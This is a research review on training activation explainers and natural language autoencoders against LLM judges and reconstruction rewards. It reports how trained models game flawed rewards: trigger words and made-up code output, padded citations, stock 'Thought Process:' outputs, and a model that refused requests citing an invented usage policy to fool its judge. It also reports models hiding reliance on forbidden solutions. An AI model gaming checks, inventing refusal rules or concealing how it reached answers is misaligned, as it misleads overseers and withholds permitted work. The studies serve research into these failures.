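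A judge that is given a correct answer, known as a reference, only has to compare the two answers. Shenoy and colleagues gave their judge references when they trained introspection adapters. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward systems that use references, also includes a prompt for judging without one, in which the judge must decide whether a proposed solution to a maths problem is correct. This is harder than comparing two answers, but a good enough judge can solve the problem itself. It cannot work out facts that the text leaves open, so its score on maths or general questions without references is weak evidence of how well it would judge explanations of activations. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large evaluation of judge models, used three text-only benchmarks, so it does not test this case.

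Statistics can correct for some of a judge's errors, but this too requires known answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) concludes that human-labeled examples are essential for removing a judge's bias. Such labels exist for ordinary questions. For example, the dataset *No Free Labels* has human verdicts on whether chatbots' answers are correct, including answers to accounting questions.

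When a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. To get those labels for open questions about activations, researchers first need a way to establish the true answers.

### When a grader agrees with people

A judge can agree closely with people and still provide no evidence that an explanation is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspects a test but doesn't say so. They sampled 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts, generated an explanation for the activation at each token, and had a grader decide whether each explanation showed awareness of a test. They counted a transcript as aware if any of its 50 explanations did.

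The grader's main difficulty was distinguishing explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe a task's format or subject. For example, an explanation describing "a safety evaluation context" counted as aware, but one describing a chemistry exam format did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

This is strong evidence that the grader reads explanations the way the researchers do. But the grader would have given the same verdict on "a safety evaluation context" if the explainer had made that up. Neither the grader nor the researchers could check what the model believed, so they could agree on every explanation and still be wrong about the belief.

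Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the model's true belief is unobservable. They tested the explanations by changing things that should make the model more or less suspicious, such as making test prompts more realistic, and checking whether the measured awareness rose or fell as expected.

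## How does training exploit a judge's errors?

A judge that cannot check an explanation against the activation may still be right more often than chance, because true explanations tend to fit the text better than false ones. Whether training on its verdicts helps depends partly on how often it is wrong, but more on whether the explainer can learn which explanations the judge wrongly approves.

### From approval rates to a training signal

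Suppose a judge approves true explanations with probability $a$ and false ones with probability $b$. If approval is worth 1 point and rejection 0, true explanations earn $a - b$ more points on average than false ones. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so this gap largely determines how strongly it favours the true ones. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe an analysis of random errors that predicts slower learning as the gap shrinks, no learning when it is zero and collapse when it is negative.

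DPO needs pairs. Take one true and one false explanation and assume that the judge's errors on them are independent. It approves only the false one with probability $b(1-a)$ and only the true one with probability $a(1-b)$. Otherwise the two verdicts are the same and the pair is useless. The share of untied pairs that point the wrong way is therefore

$$\frac{b(1-a)}{a(1-b) + b(1-a)}$$

Here are the results for a judge that approves 70% of true explanations, first with ordinary false explanations and then with persuasive ones:

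| False explanations approved | Mean reward gap | Tied pairs | Untied pairs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.1 | 54% | 39% |
| 80% | −0.1 | 62% | 63% |

In the first row, training would push towards the truth on average, although almost two in five preference pairs would be wrong. In the second row, it would push towards falsehood.

Selection error is the probability that the judge prefers the worse of two answers. If each tie counts as half an error, this judge's selection error is $(1 - (a - b))/2$, which is 45% in the first row and 55% in the second. A judge that approves everything has a selection error of 50%, the same as a coin flip.

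### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The calculation treats $b$ as fixed, which is only correct if the judge's errors are random, meaning they don't depend on what the answer says. Systematic errors do depend on it, for example when the judge favours a certain keyword. A model can learn to trigger these errors, which raises $b$ during training.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two types on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect checker and added errors to it, so they always knew the model's true accuracy. These are their results for Qwen3-1.7B:

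| Error added to the checker | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Approves a random half of the wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Approves any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

With "Certainly", the model began its answers with the word and mostly kept its correct working. Once nearly every answer earned full marks, it had little left to learn from, and its accuracy stalled. With "python", it learned to write code and then make up the output.

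The damage depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and on whether answers with the trigger tended to be right. The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the damage, since accuracy could collapse even when that rate was very low. The checker also had to make the error consistently for the model to exploit it. When it approved wrong "python" answers only half the time, the model didn't exploit the error, presumably because correct answers still received more reward.

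Using a perfect checker at every tenth step largely repaired the runs that had stalled, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning.

### How harmful is random noise?

Several studies have found that models can learn despite many random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write code and reversed the test results of every answer to a random share of the problems. Reversing the results for 20% of problems lowered the model's score by less than 1 percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2, though the confidence intervals allow for larger losses.

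The mathematics of GRPO helps explain this. Reversing all the rewards in a group turns each advantage into its negative. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $1 - 2p$ times the correct one, so at 20% it has the correct sign and is 60% as large. Errors on individual answers did more harm, apparently because they scramble the ranking within a group. An error rate of 10% on individual answers lowered the best score by nearly 4 points.

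Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*. They trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems and found that sampling up to 32 answers per problem did not close the gap caused by a noisy checker. They also concluded that rejecting correct answers does more harm than approving wrong ones. Their evidence for this ranking is weak, because they ran each setting once and the equation they fitted to their main results predicts that a 30% rate of either error alone would *raise* accuracy by about 8 points.

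In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), wrongly approving 10% of incorrect answers hurt GRPO more than wrongly rejecting 10% of correct ones. Its average score fell from 48.4 to 46.8 in the first case and to 47.8 in the second. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) suggests that the training method matters. If a checker only selects examples for supervised training, rejecting a correct answer just leaves one example out, whereas in reinforcement learning it penalises the model for a correct answer. In the paper's supervised experiments, discarding three quarters of the correct answers caused no measurable harm.

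Even a systematic error may do little harm if the model cannot reproduce it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied flaws in a real set of programming tests. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, these flaws inflated the training reward by about 8 points but did not affect accuracy on new problems, and the model did not exploit them increasingly over 800 steps.

### Can a model find the errors of an LLM judge?

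A model can trigger errors in LLM judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that were given the correct answer for comparison. Some still approved responses that contained only a colon or an opening such as "Thought process:" up to 80% of the time. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers trained a model against a vulnerable judge, 94% of its outputs became "Thought Process:". In another study they cover, retraining the judge on known tricks prevented this kind of collapse, but a new search found more tricks that worked.

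Training can also exploit a judge through less absurd answers. Suppose an explainer's answers start out as 50% true, 40% plainly false and 10% persuasively false, and the judge approves 70%, 55% and 80% of them respectively. The persuasive false answers then receive the highest average reward. The average gap still looks safe, because the judge approves 60% of the false answers overall, as in the first row of the earlier table.

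Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal result of such training gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the answer's starting probability, $r(y)$ is its average reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. As the penalty weakens, the example develops like this:

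| Penalty $\beta$ | True | Plainly false | Persuasively false | Approved by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 10% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 59% | 22% | 19% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 40% | 2% | 59% | 76% |
| 0.025 | 8% | 0% | 92% | 79% |

At first, training mainly removes plainly false answers, and the explainer improves. After that, training replaces true answers with persuasive false ones. The judge's approval rises throughout, so it doesn't reveal the change.

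Exploiting a judge's errors in training is known as overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They treated one reward model's scores as the truth and trained a model against a second reward model that imitated the first. The second reward model's scores kept rising after the first's had begun to fall, and the gap depended on how far the trained model had moved from its starting point.

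Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the same design with LLM judges. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the models trained against them again received rising training rewards but falling reference scores.

Models trained against judges that reasoned before scoring also did well with the reference judge, but one of them did so by fooling it. This model had learned to refuse requests, cite an invented usage policy and add an assessment saying that the refusal was appropriate. The same tactic fooled GPT-4.1, and the model won about 90% of creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. A stronger judge is therefore not a safe substitute for known answers when checking whether training worked.

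Plesner and colleagues replaced their tests with an LLM judge that predicted whether code would pass them, and could check the judge's scores against known answers. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the judge's scores kept rising while the true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 achieved with real tests. They trained only one model with each judge, so it isn't clear which difference between the judges mattered.

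### An experiment with an exact measure of faithfulness

None of these experiments scored explanations against the true reasons for a decision. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found a task where a program can calculate those reasons. The task uses policy gates, which are programs that allow or block an AI agent's actions. Each gate applies a list of rules to ten features of a request, such as the user's role and whether the message contains credentials. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough to run the gate on all of them.

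For each decision, the program finds every minimal sufficient reason. A sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, and it is minimal if removing any feature from the set would leave the decision unsettled. For example, if a gate blocks every request that sends credentials to a public website, "contains credentials" and "public website" can form such a set.

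The model being trained, Qwen3-4B, sees the rules, the request and the decision, and writes a short explanation. Its true score combines two quantities:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Recall, $R$, is the largest share of any one such reason that the explanation covers. Excessive length and stating the wrong decision each lower the score slightly. An explanation that cites only the three features that matter scores 1. Adding five irrelevant features lowers precision to 3/8 and the score to 0.55.

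Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven flawed versions of this reward, which they call verifiers. To audit the verifiers, they wrote test explanations with known citations. Some were faithful, while others left out relevant features, cited everything or cited only irrelevant features. They used these explanations to measure each verifier's selection error and whether its scores were too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic).

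They trained a model against each verifier for 150 steps, while the exact program scored every explanation without influencing the training. The true score started at 0.731 on gates that the model had not trained on. Two final scores in the table mean two runs:

| Reward used in training | Selection error | Average bias | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
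| Sufficiency: do the cited features settle the decision? | 0.209 | Optimistic | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only, with no penalty for irrelevant features | 0.193 | Optimistic | 0.692 |
| Outcome only: is the stated decision correct? | 0.453 | Optimistic | 0.714 |
| Noise: a 15% chance of misreading each feature | 0.192 | Pessimistic | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.066 | Pessimistic | 0.875, 0.840 |
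| Coarse categories that merge similar features | 0.036 | Optimistic | 0.844, 0.806 |
| LLM judge that identifies the cited features | 0.090 | Pessimistic | 0.865 |

The researchers measured the selection errors in the table in an audit after these training runs. An audit on a single gate before any training gave similar figures for the two worst cases, 0.208 for sufficiency and 0.504 for outcome only.

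The exact reward raised the true score to 0.871 on average. With the sufficiency reward, the first run ended with a reported score of 0.940 on the test gates, while the true score had fallen to 0.667. The model had learned padding, or citing features whether or not they matter. Adding a feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so an explanation that cites every feature gets the full score. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations got slightly shorter, so a length limit would not have caught the padding.

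The outcome-only reward failed for another reason. The prompt already gives the decision, so nearly every explanation stated it correctly and earned the same score. As a result, 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal, and the true score drifted down to 0.714.

Noise did almost as much damage as padding in these runs. With a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features, a verifier misreads at least one in about 80% of explanations. After adjusting for the share of steps that had any training signal, the researchers estimate that optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same selection error. They argue that this is because optimistic verifiers reward a bad habit the model can adopt, while pessimistic ones mostly waste signal by marking down good answers.

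The size of these effects is uncertain. The team repeated the work with different software, two base models and several other changes. The sufficiency reward lowered the true score in all ten comparisons, seven of them by more than two standard errors. But the drop ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and several planned tests did not explain the difference. Noise at 15% lowered the true score by less than 0.02. All the models had about 4 billion parameters, because a larger one did not fit on the team's hardware.

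### Why did the LLM judge do no harm?

The run with an LLM judge ended at 0.865, level with the exact reward. The researchers had informally expected it to go wrong, because at the start the judge scored explanations at 0.884 on average when their true average was 0.731. The audit had suggested that the run would go well, since it found a low selection error and a slight pessimistic bias. The result is evidence that an LLM judge can supply a good reward, although it comes from one run.

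However, the judge only listed the features that each explanation cited, and the exact program then checked whether those features were the real reasons. Deciding whether an explanation mentions the user's role is similar to deciding whether an explanation of an activation mentions a test, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' grader did well.

A judge has no such program to rely on when it scores activation explanations without a known answer, so it must also decide whether each claim is true. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend using an LLM judge only after its rankings pass an audit against exact scores, but no such scores exist for open questions about activations.

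Their experiment also used no activations. The explanations were about why a gate made a decision, and the prompt contained all the information needed to work that out. A judge assessing explanations of hidden states has less information to work from.

### When the reward model cannot see how the answer came about

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, studied a closer parallel, in which a reward model scores a model's account of its own reasoning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B maths problems with a "maths book" that included the solutions, and told it not to use them. The reward model received the prompt and the response, but could not detect whether the model had used the solution. It scored correct answers highly unless the response said that the model had used it.

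The researchers sampled 16 responses per problem and kept the one with the highest reward. Accuracy rose from 75.2% with a single response to 93.6%, while the share of responses that mentioned using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Some of the gain came from picking better answers in general, but replacing the solution with an unrelated one still lowered accuracy by 15 points. This means the model relied on the solution far more often than its responses mentioned.

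DPO on the reward model's preferences had a similar effect. The experiments covered two tasks, two reward models and two ways of generating answers. In seven of the eight comparisons, the trained model relied more on the forbidden information without admitting it correspondingly more often. Telling the reward model whether removing that information changed the answer made misleading explanations less common.

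### What would a judge of activation explanations overpay for?

Nobody has published the selection error of a judge that scores open-ended activation explanations, so we can only infer that these results apply to activation oracles. The most likely problem is an optimistic judge that approves any explanation in which it can't find an error.

Vague answers would do well because the judge couldn't call them wrong. "The model is considering how to respond" is true of almost any activation taken just before a reply, so the oracle can write it without reading the activation. The claim that the model "senses a tension between its goals" is also safe, because no text could contradict it.

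An answer that echoes the text is even less likely to be marked wrong. If the target model's input describes a contract dispute, the oracle can answer that the model is thinking about contracts and legal obligations. The judge can confirm all of this from the text, so rewarding such answers would be one way for training to produce the text-guessing strategy.

Padding could also carry over to explanations of activations. An oracle might list ten themes that the activation could contain, and a judge that looks for one good insight might reward the list even if the other nine themes are wrong. The recall-only reward had the same flaw because it didn't penalize wrong claims.

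A rubric that rewards specific claims, like the one Bauer and colleagues used, discourages vague answers, but training might then replace them with persuasive false ones. Their oracle was already giving both vague and persuasive false answers before reinforcement learning. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the serious failures that faulty rewards caused mostly grew out of habits the model already had.

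A judge could also be pessimistic and reject true claims that the text does not support. Training would then be more likely to leave good answers unrewarded than to reward a particular trick, though it could still push the oracle back towards claims that the text supports. Researchers could find out which way a judge errs by estimating $a$ and $b$ on models whose secret word they know, such as the Taboo models. They would need to measure both rates again during training, because the oracle's later false answers may be more persuasive than its early ones.

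## Why do explanations collapse into a few stock answers?

Bauer and colleagues did not diagnose why DPO so often made their activation oracle collapse. Several known effects of preference training could be responsible, though the evidence for them comes from other kinds of language model.

Mode collapse in an explainer should be judged by whether its answers depend on the activation. Research on language models usually treats mode collapse as a lack of variety, such as telling the same joke about coffee five times in a row, but an explainer can repeat itself for good reason. If an activation contains one secret word, every answer about it should name that word.

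Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, separate these two things with an identity from information theory:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

For an explainer, $X$ is the activation and $Z$ is the explanation. $H(Z)$ measures how varied the explanations are overall, and $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how varied they are for a single activation. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much an explanation reveals about which activation it came from. It is close to zero in a collapsed explainer, even if $H(Z \mid X)$ is high because the explainer phrases the same empty statement in many ways. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse, and found it in the written reasoning of models they trained to solve puzzles and maths problems.

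*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) gives an example of collapse under GRPO. A model trained to learn people's preferences through questions gave eight users with different preferences the same three questions in the same order. It had no information about them when it asked the first question, but it could have adapted the other two to their replies.

Collapse also makes agreement between samples misleading. Bauer and colleagues' oracle was usually right about a secret word when its samples agreed, but a collapsed explainer's samples would agree whether or not they were right.

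Conversely, an oracle can give a constant answer and still be using information from the activation. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the question is about, even before any training on a judge's verdicts. When they asked the original oracle whether a response was sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear), its accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance. But when they ranked the responses by how strongly the oracle favoured "Yes", a sycophantic response came above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time.

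### A safe answer that scores well everywhere

The penalty for moving away from the starting model is usually a KL penalty. As in the earlier example with persuasive false answers, the ideal explainer weights each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. A high score therefore counts for more when the penalty is weak. Suppose the vague but safe answer "The model is considering how to respond" has a starting probability of 1% and scores 1.0. Specific answers make up the other 99% and score 0.6 each, because the judge doubts some of their details.

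| Penalty $\beta$ | Probability of the stock answer |
|---|---|
| Before training | 1% |
| 0.2 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 36% |
| 0.05 | 97% |

The stock answer is equally safe for other activations, so the explainer ends up repeating it for all of them. If each text had its own highest-scoring answer, the explainer would settle on one answer per text. It would then be guessing from the text, but its answers would not have collapsed, because they would still differ between texts.

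GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two answers become equally likely when the penalty weight $\beta$ equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their starting log-probabilities. If we treat the specific answers in the example as one group, this happens at $\beta = 0.4/\ln 99$, or about 0.087. Researchers often use much weaker penalties. At $\beta = 0.001$, a reward difference of just 0.1 makes one of two initially equal answers about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. So even perfect optimisation can produce collapse, because collapse can be the correct solution to the training problem.

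*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, but only in the sense that every answer keeps a probability above zero. In the example at $\beta = 0.05$, all the specific answers together keep 3%, which satisfies the theorem but would be of little use to anyone reading the output.

The same reasoning applies to DPO, because its loss comes from the same formula. DPO assumes that a reward gap of $d$ makes the judge prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, so a gap of 0.4 corresponds to 60%. At $\beta = 0.1$, a judge that prefers the stock answer over specific ones only 60% of the time could therefore raise the stock answer's probability from 1% to more than a third. If the judge preferred it every time, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, and no value of $\beta$ would limit the gap.

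Answers can also collapse under GRPO when the judge gives them all nearly the same score, because any KL penalty or bonus for varied output still affects training, and neither depends on what the input says. Wang and colleagues tested this by sorting their prompts by how much the rewards varied between answers to the same prompt, then training a separate model on each quarter. The less the rewards varied, the worse the model performed and the less its reasoning depended on the input.

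### DPO can make both answers less likely

The DPO loss depends on how probable the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose both start at 10%, and training reduces the preferred answer to 1% and the rejected one to 0.01%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49, even though about 19 percentage points of probability have moved to answers the judge never compared.

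In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability during training. Using a single prompt and one-word answers, they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. In a larger experiment, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

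Razin and colleagues found that displacement gets worse when the model represents the two answers similarly. This could be a problem for oracles, since two samples about the same activation may differ only in a detail, such as whether the model is about to recheck a sum or an assumption. Similar wording is only a rough guide to which pairs are harmful. The paper's measure, which uses the model's hidden states, identified those pairs, while measures based on shared tokens did not.

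Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, explain why the KL penalty does not prevent this. They prove that the DPO loss would be the same if the penalty covered only the answers in the training pairs. Under that narrower penalty, if some answer outside the pair has at least as high a reward as those in it, both answers in the pair have at most 37% of their starting probability at the optimum.

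The lost probability tends to go to whatever the model was already most likely to say. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured it in Pythia-410M, a small language model. DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred answers by 11.9, making them roughly 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of rejected answers fell by 26.35, while that of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85. If an oracle's most likely output is a default such as "No", squeezing would make that default even more common. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that GRPO also lowers the probability of some answers, so the effect need not be limited to DPO.

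DPO does not always lead to collapse. Zhao and colleagues' explainer went through four rounds with almost none. Shenoy and colleagues required a score gap between the two reports in each pair, which may have kept the reports different enough to limit displacement, though they did not test this.

### Do judges favour typical wording?

A preference for familiar phrasing could also push an explainer towards stock answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied this in human ratings. In *Verbalized Sampling*, they model the reward as

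$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

leaving out a noise term. Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. To estimate $\alpha$, they took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal ratings for correctness and checked whether the more typical response got a higher rating for helpfulness. It did, with $\alpha$ at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which language model measured typicality.

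Training that combines this reward with a KL penalty raises the starting probabilities of equally good answers to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$. Suppose two such answers start at 60% and 40%. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, the power is 2 and the more typical answer rises to 69%. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ stays at 0.1, the power is 6 and it rises to 92%. Typicality acts as a tie-breaker, which matters most when the judge cannot otherwise separate the answers.

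The evidence that LLM judges share this preference is mixed. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that most of the judges it tested favoured low-perplexity text, meaning text to which the judge assigns high probability, more strongly than people did, though these were older models. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared answers in different languages and found only a weak correlation (about −0.3 to −0.4) between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that familiarity was not a substantial cause of judges' preference for their own selections.

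The narrowing may begin before preference training. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some model families lose most of their variety during supervised training and others during DPO, and some models end up too varied. Comparing an oracle's answers before and after DPO would show how much they had already collapsed before it.

### The swap test

An oracle that outputs "The model is considering how to respond" for all activations would fail the swap test in Bauer and colleagues' rubric.

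An oracle can pass this test by recognising the words at the positions where the researchers took the activations. The team's benchmark, AObench, therefore includes a stricter version called Activation Sensitivity, which keeps those words the same and changes the text before them. For example, a target model might write "So the answer must be 12" after working through a problem, or after a user has hinted that the answer is 12. The oracle receives activations only from that sentence. If it only recognises the words, it will give the same answer in both cases. To tell them apart, it has to use information about the earlier text that the target model carried forward into these activations.

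The stricter test still does not rule out text inversion, because the oracle might recover the user's hint from the activations and infer the rest. It also does not show whether the answers are true. Suppose four Taboo models have the secret words "tree", "moon", "gold" and "ship", and an oracle answers "moon", "gold", "ship" and "tree", respectively. Its answer changes every time and is always wrong. Yet the mutual information between activations and answers is at its maximum, since each answer identifies exactly one model.

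A swap test used as a reward can also penalise correct answers. If the question is whether the target model is lying, and the model is honest in both contexts, the correct answer is "No" both times. The test is fair only when the true answers differ, and for open questions nobody knows whether they do.

### Remedies and their evidence

The simplest remedy is a stronger KL penalty. In the earlier example, raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2 cuts the stock answer's share from 97% to 7%. But a stronger penalty also weakens useful learning, and it keeps the explainer close to a starting model that may already be vague or default to "No". Wang and colleagues found that changing the penalty's strength affected the variety of the reasoning more than its dependence on the input. They got better results by training only on prompts where the rewards varied most. With GRPO, this raised average success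 on four tasks by 3.7 percentage points, although it lowered success on one task by 3 points.

GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the reward instead, so that every answer scoring above a threshold ends up equally likely. This improved quality and variety in language models and in models that design molecules. For an explainer, it would protect specific answers only if they scored above the threshold, and it would also protect false answers that did.

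For displacement, researchers can change the DPO loss. Mouiche and Bahi compared several options on Pythia-410M, measuring the change in log-probability for preferred answers and for unrelated ones:

| Method | Change from standard DPO | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Extended supervised training | More supervised training first | −12.2 | −20.3 |
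| DPO-Shift | Adjusts the weight on rejected answers across all pairs | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Ties the implied reward to a fixed target | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | Stops pushing down rejected answers that are already unlikely | +1.2 to +1.3 | −1.4 to −3.9 |

Gate-DPO is their own method, and this comparison used one small model and 5,000 preference pairs. The comparison shows that researchers can largely avoid displacement, but not that avoiding it would have fixed Bauer and colleagues' oracle.

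Mixing in supervised data should also help, because its correct answers vary with the activation, so an explainer that always says the same thing gets a high loss. Bauer and colleagues recommend taking at least 10% of the data at every stage from other tasks, because their oracles forgot tasks that were missing from a stage. They did not test whether this prevents collapse under DPO. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the probability of preferred answers stayed nearly constant with a supervised term in the DPO loss, but the experiment had no comparison run without that term. Razin and colleagues found that removing preference pairs whose two answers had similar representations protected refusals better than adding a supervised term.

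A contrastive reward would target collapse by scoring how well an explanation can be matched to its own activation among a set. Wang and colleagues use a similar calculation to monitor training. They compute the probability of a piece of the model's reasoning under each prompt in a batch, then check whether it is highest under the prompt that produced it. With 64 prompts, reasoning that doesn't depend on the input passes only 1.56% of the time. The equivalent for an explainer would compute an explanation's probability under each activation, without a judge. However, the oracle that mixed up the four secret words would get full marks, because the score depends on which activation an explanation came from, not on whether the explanation describes it accurately.

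## Does rewarding reconstruction of the activation solve the problem?

Training for reconstruction, like a contrastive score, uses the activation itself instead of a judge. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines a good explanation as one that lets a second model accurately rebuild the activation, because nobody can directly check what the activation encodes. No one has to supply answers or read the explanations during training.

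### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from the target model. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take activations from a middle-to-late layer and scale each one to length 1. One round trip goes as follows:

1. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. A special token marks the vector's place, and the software replaces the numbers that normally represent this token with the activation, multiplied by a constant.
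2. The verbaliser writes an explanation of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that the activation came from, reads the explanation. A learned linear map turns its own activation at the last token into a guess at the original.
4. The software compares the guess with the original and gives the verbaliser the reward

$$r(h, z) = -\|h - AR(z)\|^2$$

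Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the explanation and $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's guess. The reward is 0 for a perfect copy and becomes more negative as the guess gets worse. In the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, this reward replaces the judge's score in GRPO. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations by ordinary regression, which moves its guesses closer to the true activations.

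The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - AR(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many activations. Suppose that always guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.50, and the NLA's guesses give 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70.

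Training cannot start from plain copies of the target model, because a copy writes nonsense when it first receives an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a supervised warm start. They cut passages off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the lists. After the warm start, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

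Joint training then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the NLAs in the study. A KL penalty kept the verbaliser's style close to what it was after the warm start. Joint training takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, it took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

### What the reward pays for

Rewarding reconstruction discourages the stock answers that a judge might accept. If the verbaliser writes "The model is considering how to respond" for every activation, the reconstructor can only guess the mean, and the FVE is 0. The reward also depends on more than the prompt. Two Taboo models with different secret words produce different activations from the same prompt, so a verbaliser that ignores the difference loses some reward.

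But the reward does not require the explanation to be true. Take any NLA and any rule that swaps explanations one for one, such as exchanging "tree" and "moon" wherever they appear. Let the verbaliser write the swapped version $s(z)$ in place of $z$, and let the reconstructor undo the swap before guessing. The new reconstructor $AR'$ then satisfies

$$\|h - AR'(s(z))\|^2 = \|h - AR(z)\|^2$$

so the reward is exactly the same, although every explanation that mentioned a tree now mentions the moon. This is the oracle that mixed up four secret words again, except that its errors now come with a partner that can decode them.

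Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can describe an activation wrongly and still contain enough information to identify it, which is all the reconstructor needs. They add that FVE compares vectors rather than claims, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the explanation is true.

Real reconstructors start as language models, which already use "tree" to mean tree, and keeping that meaning should be easier than learning an arbitrary code. This is a good reason to expect some truth in the explanations, and the warm start and the KL penalty strengthen it. But neither is part of the reconstruction objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in the objective requires an explanation to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

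An independent version of the method illustrates the gap. Chalnev developed it at about the same time, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, and trained it on Qwen3-8B. In a test with 1,000 activations, the rebuilt activation was closer to its own original than to any other 95.7% of the time. Yet for a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the explanation at one token described Sarah giving away marbles. It had the right structure, a female character giving away countable things, but the wrong person and objects.

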